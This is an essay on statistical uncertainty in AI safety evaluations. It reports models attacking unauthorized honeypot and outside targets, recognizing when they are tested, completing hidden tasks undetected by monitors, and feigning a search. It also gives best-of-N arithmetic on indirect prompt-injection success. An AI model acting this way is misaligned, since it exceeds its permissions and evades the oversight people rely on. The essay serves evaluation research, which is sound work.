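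In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 production samples from an earlier model, GPT-5.4, for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed, more cautiously, that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They therefore claimed to rule out only kinds that occur in more than 0.00286% of cases, which is about 20 expected cases in the sample. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, nearly seven times lower.

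In the same study, Williams and colleagues used simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured how often it did so in real use. Their worst forecast was for how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the production software. But the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases, across three releases, where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. These forecasts were for ChatGPT conversations, and coding agents are harder to simulate. Still, the results suggest that the finding that Astra does better than Sol is more trustworthy than the 53% figure.

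### At least one success in many attempts

An attacker can often try again. In OpenAI's automated test of hidden malicious instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, so the average attack succeeded 0.21% of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

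With *p* at 0.21%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts if every scenario were equally vulnerable. When some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly immune, extra attempts mostly go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or ones that hardly ever break. Putting the average *p* into the formula then overestimates the attacker's chance of success. The table shows three invented tests in which 1% of attempts succeed on average.

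| How vulnerability varies | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios equally vulnerable | 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Most nearly immune, a few vulnerable | 1% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% always fall, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row is for success rates that follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proves that under a beta distribution the share of scenarios still unbroken eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−α). This is much slower than the exponential fall in the first row. α depends on how many scenarios are almost immune, which is hard to measure with only a few attempts at each.

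The correct calculation finds the chance of at least one success for each scenario, then averages the results. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to predict success at large *k* from a fitted distribution, and finds that one way of fitting the curve gives too much weight to the hardest items. Even for one scenario, the formula is biased when *p* is an estimate, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows with simulations. For example, if the true success rate is 10% and an evaluator estimates it from ten attempts, the formula on average gives a 35% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but the true chance is 41%. The combinatorial formula for pass@*k* avoids this bias, but it needs at least *k* attempts at every scenario.

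Gray Swan's rates for success within 15 attempts, 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, are the right kind of average. But a reader can't use them to estimate a more persistent attacker's success without knowing how vulnerability varies between behaviours. With 100 independent attempts, the rate for Astra could be anywhere from 8.5%, if attacks always work on some behaviours and never on the rest, to 45%, if all behaviours are equally vulnerable. For Sol the range is 27% to 88%. OpenAI's chart also includes the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, which would narrow both ranges.

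A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition on Gray Swan's platform that counted each interaction with a model as an attempt. Participants saw the response and could keep trying before they submitted an attack for judging, so a success rate per submission would be higher than a rate per attempt. OpenAI's benchmark used 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so it doesn't measure how well people could do by adapting their attacks to Astra.

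### What more trials can't settle

In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier, unauthorized target (a "honeypot") nearby. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, because the test used only two planted services. Even thousands of clean runs would show only that Astra leaves those two services alone. If we treat the services as a sample of all the systems Astra might attack, the sample size is closer to two, and the upper bound on the share it would attack is 78% after two clean trials.

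UK AISI's results support this caution. The same model that never attacked the honeypot attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of a different hacking simulation. The LessWrong post argues that Astra improved most on narrow tests, and that this suggests its training fixes one failure at a time without solving the underlying problem. OpenAI replies in effect that it built several of the tests after training ended and never trained Astra on honeypots of this kind. Part of the pattern also has a less worrying explanation. A broad test covers many behaviours, and the monitor's mistaken flags keep its rate above zero however well the model behaves. But this doesn't easily explain the UK AISI result, which is good evidence that the zero rate on the honeypot doesn't extend to similar situations.

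Kaur argues mathematically that a test run with no failures limits how high the failure rate can be on prompts like those in the test, but sets no limit on the rate in use unless something links the two rates. For example, a model could fail only on a type of request that is common among users and missing from the test.

Test results are even weaker evidence about behaviour in real use when models can recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard evaluations and about 5% of real conversations. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial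 evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But other developers' models have attacked real systems after wrongly saying that their environment was simulated, so a model's stated belief that its environment is fake offers little reassurance. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

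UK AISI reports that its improved test software mostly stopped models from recognizing a test by its environment, but that models could still identify alignment tests from the task itself when asked to. UK AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in the text. UK AISI has described a suite of 297 scenarios for such tests. If Astra tried each one once, the upper bound on its rate of sabotage would be 1.0%, but only for the kinds of sabotage those scenarios allow.

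Even realistic tests will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance, which could make such failures measurable with a practical number of simulated conversations. This method would still miss failures that depend on a new model's abilities if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use them.

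## Judging a result against a danger threshold

Safety frameworks name capabilities that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A developer has to judge whether a new model has such a capability and, if it might, whether the safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go from test scores to these judgments in different ways, so uncertainty affects their decisions at different points.

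### From scores to decisions at three companies

Anthropic sets threshold scores for "notable" performance on its automated biology tests, but passing one has no automatic consequence. Staff weigh the scores and experts' ratings, then decide whether the model fits the written definition of a capability level. A model reaches the CB-1 level if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and concludes that it falls short of CB-2, the level for novel weapons.

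A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Its main evidence on the first condition is that its staff used Mythos 5.1 every day and don't think it is close to replacing them. Anthropic no longer relies on its automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from staff impressions, which have no error bar, and from measures of acceleration, which Anthropic mostly withholds from the public and which would be slow to show a recent change.

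OpenAI's rule for its top cyber level, Critical, is more specific. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI combines benchmarks with expert assessments to decide, and much of the uncertainty is about how far a few successes show that a model could do this to "many" systems.

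Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level". Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these levels along with "early warning evaluations", tests meant to alert the company when a model is getting close to one. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber capabilities in early 2026 but did not reach the critical level.

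The distance between the two levels has to cover both measurement error and progress between tests. Suppose a test had an alert score *A* and a critical score *C*, that a model could improve by up to *g* points before the next test, and that its measured score had a standard error of *s*. For a 95% chance of an alert before the model reaches *C*, the gap must satisfy

*C* − *A* ≥ *g* + 1.645*s*

If models gain up to 10 points between tests and the standard error is 4 points, the alert has to be set about 17 points below the critical score, *C*. DeepMind defines its critical levels in words, so it can't take *C* directly from a test, and the size of the margin is partly a judgment.

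Google DeepMind (2025) has since described a broader risk assessment around these tests, and in April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses each area of risk separately and has sections on elicitation and outside testing. To check its verdicts, a reader can look in the parts headed "CCL Assessment" for the alert level, the number of trials and any interval behind each one. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review on the blog thezvi, that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant.

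The verdicts he quotes contain two hedges. DeepMind "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" the first critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth. "Cannot rule out" expresses doubt about the evidence, while "approaching" places the model below the level. DeepMind could have used the same wording for a model just short of the threshold or for one it had struggled to test.

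### One success and many failures

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra illustrates why it is easier to show that a capability exists than that it doesn't. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Experts can run a working exploit to check it. Once they have confirmed that it works, many failed attempts elsewhere would lower the estimated success rate but would not change the finding that Astra can produce one.

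The benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. That is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if Astra had succeeded on all 20 in single attempts, the 95% Wilson interval would extend down to 84%. During this test, Astra also found and exploited two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, which is better evidence on whether it meets the Critical threshold than any score on known vulnerabilities.

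These successes don't show that Astra meets every part of OpenAI's definition. The definition requires "many" systems, but the post describes only one browser, one operating system and the browser engine used in the benchmarks. The definition also requires no human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much the experts guided Astra. Its summary uses a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step". Concluding from a few verified successes that Astra meets the full definition is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the consequences of a mistake in each direction.

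A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *L* the expected loss from releasing such a model without stronger safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding them, a developer should add them once the probability *p* that the model meets the danger threshold exceeds 2%. A developer can therefore sensibly act when it "cannot rule out" that a model meets the threshold. OpenAI did so on 7 August, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra meets the threshold. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release as a result, and expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

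Ruling out a capability takes many trials without a success, such as the 299 needed for an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. It also takes good elicitation, because the bound applies only to the model as tested. If a determined user with better tools could succeed ten times as often, a 1% bound in the laboratory would be a 10% bound for that user.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers on the day that OpenAI announced Astra's designation. A model in the upper tier can run cyber operations entirely on its own and develop new offensive capabilities. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to that tier but that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". The strength of this evidence depends on what Anthropic tested. ExploitBench and the Firefox test both start the model from a known bug, so neither tests whether it can find new ones. Anthropic also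 gives no upper bound on how often something it hasn't seen might occur. It added safeguards against offensive use anyway, so the choice of tier matters less.

### A score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. Anthropic doesn't say in the text how many attempts each score is based on, but a reader can calculate how many it would take to be confident that 0.81 is really above the mark.

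A 95% interval around 0.81 excludes 0.80 only if 1.96 standard errors come to less than 0.01, so the standard error must be below about 0.005. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average of *n* runs is σ/√*n*, and

*n* > ( 1.96σ / 0.01 )²

Assuming σ = 0.05, this comes to about 96 runs. Rounding also matters, because a printed 0.81 could be anything from 0.805 to 0.815. The table gives the approximate number of runs for several values of σ.

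| Standard deviation between runs | True average 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 61 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 384 | 96 | 43 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1,537 | 384 | 171 | 8 |

The last column covers the other task, where a few runs are enough. The table's figures apply if Anthropic already knows σ. If it had to estimate σ from the same runs, the number of runs in the last column would rise from two to about five. A new study of the first task would need more runs than the table lists. If the model's true score were 0.81, 96 runs would give only an even chance of excluding 0.80, and an 80% chance would take about 196 runs.

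More runs would not fix a bias in the elicitation, and that bias could easily be larger than 0.01. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused. If one attempt in 20 had been a refusal that scored zero, an average of 0.81 would mean that the other attempts averaged 0.85.

Anthropic would have applied the same protections to Mythos 5.1 if it had scored 0.79, because it was already treating earlier, generally weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities and protecting them in the same way. Another hundred runs to settle the second decimal place would therefore have been a waste. Anthropic claims only that the results support the view that the model "may" cross CB-1, and the score of 0.81 does not prove that the model passed the mark.

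Precision would be more useful for CB-2, because Anthropic does claim that Mythos 5.1 is below that threshold. But its automated tests can no longer support that claim. The model passed the lower of two marks on the RNA design test and the only mark on a test of predicting which virus shells will assemble correctly. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", so failing one would be evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing one doesn't show whether the model has reached it. Anthropic's claim therefore depends mainly on what human experts saw.

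### What a few experts can establish

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

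The three chemists' ratings average 2, with a standard error of 1.0. With only three ratings, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from −2.3 to 6.3, which is wider than the whole scale. The absence of a 4 is also weak evidence. By the zero-event formula, three ratings below 4 are compatible with up to 63% of such chemists giving a 4, and ten would still allow up to 26%.

The disagreement between the experts is more informative than their average rating. The chemist who gave a 0 may have asked about a harder problem, used the model less skilfully or marked more strictly. Anthropic could separate these explanations by having every expert rate a shared set of transcripts in addition to their own. For the threat that CB-2 describes, a 3 that other experts confirmed would matter more than the median, or than a 0 from someone who couldn't get useful answers, because a well-resourced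 team could choose the people and problems with which the model works best.

The comparison with the previous model is more reliable because it comes from biologists who had tested both models, so each could judge the two by the same standard. They rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or worse. This is some evidence against a large jump in capability, although the participants generally used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1.

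Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise with Frontier Design Group, in which five PhD biologists each worked with a language-model expert on a defensive problem in agriculture. Two of the biologists specialised in the relevant field and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists.

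Five teams are too few to show whether specialists still have an advantage. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, luck alone would produce that order one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams from five. No ranking could therefore have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Graders couldn't distinguish the groups, but with so few teams, that doesn't show the groups were equal.

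The exercise also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's conclusion. Frontier Design Group believes that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees. If they are right, the model came closer to substituting for scarce experts than the red-teaming scores suggest. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise can't measure how much the model helped.

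Small panels are much better at finding specific weaknesses. Reviewers documented errors of scale, invented yields and doses, and plans that ignored stated limits on staff and space. One confirmed error proves that the model makes such errors, just as one working exploit proves a cyber capability. But CB-2 concerns what a capable team could achieve while checking the model's work, so the errors rule out CB-2 only if such a team couldn't catch or avoid them. Anthropic reports that better prompting helps with some of the failures, but that the shortage of new ideas persists even with sustained effort. It also suspects that the weaknesses were worse in the version the red teams used than in the released model. If so, the red teams' results make the released model look safer than it is, and Anthropic says this possibility modestly lowers its confidence.

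### "Low", "some uncertainty" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic holds its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether this means a 5% or a 40% chance that the judgment is wrong, and the calculation above would give different results for the two. Other fields have dealt with this problem by assigning probability ranges to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%.

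The change in Anthropic's alignment rating from "very low" to "low" is harder to translate, because the company had become less sure of its arguments but thought that they probably still supported the lower rating. Both things can be true. If the safety argument is sound with probability 1 − *q*, and the risk of catastrophe is *r*₁ when it is sound and *r*₂ when it is not, the overall risk is

(1 − *q*)*r*₁ + *q* *r*₂

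For example, if *r*₁ is 0.01% and *r*₂ is 1% (both invented values), raising *q* from 1% to 10% raises the overall risk from about 0.02% to 0.11%, more than fivefold, although no step of the argument has changed. If a company published even rough values for *q*, readers could tell whether new evidence had changed its estimate of the danger or its trust in its own reasoning.

Part of that argument is Anthropic's claim that its models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly. On a test called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks undetected 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. The older Mythos Preview managed 15% in both settings against the weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly better at undermining current oversight than Preview was at its release. This is a fair reading, since one rate is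 higher than Preview's and the other slightly lower, but here too Anthropic doesn't say what rate would have weakened the claim.

A serious objection to putting numbers on such judgments is that a figure such as 0.11% could look more exact than anything it is based on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to set priorities. Developers could avoid much of this problem by forecasting events they will later observe. For example, Anthropic could publish the probability that a larger panel would include a rating of 4, or that the company will assign CB-2 to a model within six months. Readers could then check over several releases whether events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

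Some of the wording in the 2026 documents is already tied to a number. Anthropic's criterion of a doubling in the pace of research is easier to check than DeepMind's finding of no "significant" acceleration. Anthropic also has an internal test called CoBench, in which a model diagnoses engineering problems that staff have already solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scores lower, which is evidence that it can't replace them, though a score above 85% would not show that a model could.

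METR assessed the same capability from outside and concluded that Mythos 5.1 is "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. It stressed that it was gathering evidence on capability, not verifying whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### Whether the reports support the decisions

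In 2025 critics argued that most of these reports failed to support the companies' safety claims. Companies published scores that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was below a danger level without explaining why or saying what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI judged its o3 model to be only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, although o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies, found that the most common tests were publicly described benchmarks, which models soon saturate and whose implications for real risk are uncertain.

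The critics also thought companies were underestimating their models' capabilities. On one set of cyber tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. A Google DeepMind model's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Both changes showed that a low score could result mostly from the test set-up, though neither proved that a model was dangerous.

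Companies have a reasonable case for judging the evidence as a whole instead of setting a passing score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls clear cyber thresholds "inherently difficult" to establish, because an advanced capability today may be routine defensive practice later. A fixed score would also have become outdated in biology. Mythos 5.1 scores more than twice the expert average on the virology exam, yet reviewers still found errors that a good specialist would catch. Zvi regards the three companies' decisions so far as reasonable and accepts that holistic assessment can work in a company with a strong safety culture, but he warns that it fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concludes that the flexibility of Anthropic's current policy leaves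 outsiders relying on trust.

Gupta et al. (2026) propose a more structured framework for studying whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. They note that existing studies differ in their participants, baselines, scoring and decision rules, which makes the results hard to compare. Their framework breaks such a study into separate parts, including who counts as a non-expert and which threats are in scope, and compares people using a model with people using only public tools. A developer could adopt common rules like these and still leave the final decision to judgment.

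The criticism applies much less to decisions that a model is, or may be, over a threshold. OpenAI printed the definition of Critical and described successes that bear directly on it. Anthropic has erred on the side of caution about weapons help for novices since Claude Opus 4, when it says it could no longer confidently rule out that its model would help people with basic scientific training. But after such a decision, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and the same criticism can apply to that claim. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Refusals are only one layer of protection, so no single refusal rate could show whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post what rate would have delayed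 the release further.

The 2026 documents handle decisions that a model is below a threshold better than those the critics described, but the critics' central complaint still holds in places. Anthropic now lists the weaknesses it considers disqualifying for CB-2 and concedes that its automated tests can't establish whether a model reaches that threshold. It still doesn't state what finding would have reversed its decision, although STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, calls for this. Anthropic could have committed beforehand to treating the model as CB-2 if, say, two experts independently gave it a 4, or if generalist teams matched specialists in a larger exercise. Either rule would still have left room for judgment about everything else.

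## What conference checklists ask about uncertainty

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, requires authors to complete a 16-question checklist on methods, reporting and ethics. One question is about error bars. Developers don't have to answer it in a system card, but readers can use it to check any interval reported there.

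### How the error-bar question grew

When NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, it asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a model's starting values, so the example refers to repeating an experiment with different seeds. NeurIPS (2022) kept this wording and added one sentence telling authors to answer "yes" if they reported error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main experiments, so they could truthfully answer "yes" even if their error bars were unlabelled.

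In 2023 NeurIPS widened its question about error bars to include other information about statistical significance. It now asks whether the error bars are "suitably and correctly defined". In 2024 it added detailed guidance, which the 2026 version repeats almost word for word. The guidance on this question has grown to about 200 words. The checklist has slightly fewer questions than the 18 it had in 2022, so most of the growth is in the guidance.

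### What an author has to state

In its 2026 template for papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to state four things about an error bar:

- **The source of variability.** This is what changed between the results behind the bar, such as the split between training and test data, the model's starting values, or the whole run.
- **The method of calculation.** Authors might have used a formula, a library function or a bootstrap.
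- **The assumptions.** The template's example is that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
- **The quantity plotted.** The bar could be a standard deviation or the standard error of the mean.

Whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error can make a large difference. Suppose ten runs of a test have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which describes how far a single run typically falls from the average. The standard error of the ten-run average is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points. A reader who mistakes one for the other is wrong by a factor of about three, and the factor grows with the number of runs.

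NeurIPS accepts 1-sigma error bars if authors label them as such. When authors haven't checked that errors are normal, it prefers the label "2-sigma" to "96% CI". The two bars are nearly the same length, but "96% CI" adds a claim about how often such intervals contain the true value. This is sensible advice, because on small tests the usual intervals often fall short of their stated coverage. NeurIPS could improve it by recommending intervals that work on small tests, such as Wilson's. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

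Anthropic's SHADE-Arena intervals nearly meet this standard, but the undefined "±" in its table of harmful requests falls well short.

The template's examples of variability mostly come from training models, whereas a developer testing a finished model also has to consider the choice of test items. In its error-bar question, NeurIPS doesn't ask for the number of items or trials, or for corrections for clustering or multiple comparisons. An author could treat 250 clustered trials as independent and still answer "yes", as long as the paper stated that assumption. Stating it would still help readers, who could then widen the interval themselves.

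NeurIPS asks for some of the missing information under other questions. Under limitations, it asks authors to discuss independence assumptions and to say if they used only a few datasets or runs. Under computing resources, it asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance on experiments that failed. A reader could learn from the answer that the published result was the best of several attempts.

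Other conferences ask for less or ask different questions. The International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2023), based its paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist, which had only the one-sentence guidance on error bars. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has encouraged but not required authors to add a short statement on reproducibility. The checklist for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences asks about error bars and summary statistics, and asks authors to make clear whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. The request to identify the type of result may be more useful for tests of finished models, because a best run and an average can look identical in a table.

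### What happens when an author answers "no"

NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but an author may answer "no" to the error-bar question with a justification. The template's example justification is that error bars would have taken too much computing. Written justifications were optional in 2022, but the 2026 template asks for one or two sentences after every answer, even "not applicable".

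In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. In the template, it describes the checklist as one of the factors in a review. NeurIPS does warn that reviewers will view a "no" negatively if the question is whether the abstract matches the paper's contributions or whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results, but it gives no such warning for the question about error bars.

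Much therefore depends on the individual reviewer. In its 2026 criteria for each type of paper, NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims, but doesn't mention error bars or the checklist. Its instructions are more specific in the separate track for evaluations and datasets, where it tells reviewers to assess the statistical soundness of papers that propose evaluation methods. Authors can tell in advance that a weak checklist answer probably won't get their paper rejected, but they can't hide the answer, because NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper.

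### Whether checklists change papers

There is little evidence that checklists improve the reporting of uncertainty. NeurIPS tried an earlier checklist, on reproducibility, in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that for 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars didn't apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were primarily theoretical, so authors must have given this answer for at least about 30% of the rest. Some of these papers may have had no experiments, but many authors probably had results that could vary and chose the answer that required no further work.

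Reviewers found the 2019 checklist answers useful for evaluating a submission in 34% of cases, and those submissions were more likely to be accepted. This correlation could easily arise without the checklist affecting the quality of papers, since careful authors tend to write both better papers and clearer answers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The search covered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL, and returned 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model and then human reviewers screened these, keeping the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored its test.

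The 16% figure includes papers that only reported uncertainty estimates, so the share that ran statistical tests is probably lower. People sometimes quote the figure too narrowly. Arawjo, for instance, describes it as the share of papers that ran any statistical test. The differences reported in the other 84% of papers are not necessarily false. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, points out that many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support strong claims.

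The 16% is also uncertain because reviewers can disagree about what a paper did. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement across all the categorical questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean disagreeing about 24% of papers, which is more than the 16% being measured. Agreement was probably better on whether a paper used uncertainty estimates, because that question is more factual than most of the others, but Bean and colleagues report only the average. Even so, reviewers would have had to make a great many mistakes for the true share to be a majority.

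This low figure doesn't show that checklists have failed, even though most of the papers date from after 2021. The review pools conferences with different rules and doesn't compare papers from before and after a checklist, so it's unclear what the figure would have been without the NeurIPS question.

A 2024 experiment at NeurIPS came closer to comparing checklist answers with papers. NeurIPS offered authors a language-model assistant that read their paper and commented on their answers. Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant twice, and *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that their justifications were significantly longer the second time. They may have added useful detail in response to the comments, but they chose to resubmit and there was no comparison group. Authors can also lengthen a justification without changing the paper.

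The researchers then tested that possibility by using AI to rewrite the justifications, which made the assistant significantly more lenient. NeurIPS says it built the assistant to help authors, not to verify their answers, and warns that authors could use such rewriting to give a false impression of compliance. The two results show that an answer can look better while the evidence stays the same, so a reader should look for the error bar itself before relying on a "yes". Neither result measures how often ordinary checklist answers are wrong.

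NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so it could run one on the checklist. It could give the detailed error-bar guidance to a random half of authors and the 2022 sentence to the rest. Reviewers who don't know which group a paper belongs to would then record what it reports. The difference between the groups would estimate the guidance's effect.

### Recht's objection

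The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks the error-bar question brings the wrong kind of statistics into machine learning. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he argues that researchers advanced the field by sharing data, rerunning each other's code and competing on common tests, and that significance tests and error bars contributed almost nothing. He considers systematic errors, such as a badly designed test, more important than sampling errors, and says readers can try the code to decide whether a method works. He would require only open code, data and models. He finds it absurd that NeurIPS asks authors to disclose a normal approximation but lets them withhold their code.

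Recht is especially sceptical of error bars on small tests. If a mathematics test has 15 questions, he would rather look at the answers, and he finds a machine interesting if it solves even one very hard problem. But he concedes that the 2021 question had a purpose, because some methods give stable results and others vary wildly from one seed to the next. He objects mainly to what NeurIPS added later.

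Some of the evidence supports Recht. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling to choose their items, so the usual standard error depends on an assumption that most of them don't meet. His point about single successes also applies to dangerous capabilities, where one verified exploit can matter more than an average.

Jessica Hullman, who writes on the same statistics blog as Andrew Gelman, had asked critics like Recht what they would do instead. In the comments on her post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (Hullman, 2025), she objected that authors compare their method with a few others and then conclude that it is better in general. She asked what would restrain those claims if uncertainty remained an afterthought. She was not defending significance tests, and she shared the worry that statistics can make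 weak work look rigorous. A commenter replied that overgeneralizing is a systematic error, which no sampling error bar can capture. That is true, but when authors state what an error bar covers, readers can more easily see what it leaves out.

The best reply to Recht is that open code doesn't remove the need to measure variation between runs. Suppose a reader reruns a published agent test and gets a score 3 points lower. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of an agent can differ by that much, so the drop could be due to chance or to a mistake in the code. To tell which is more likely, the reader needs to know how much scores usually vary between runs. Open code makes it possible to measure that variation, but someone still has to do the runs and report the result.

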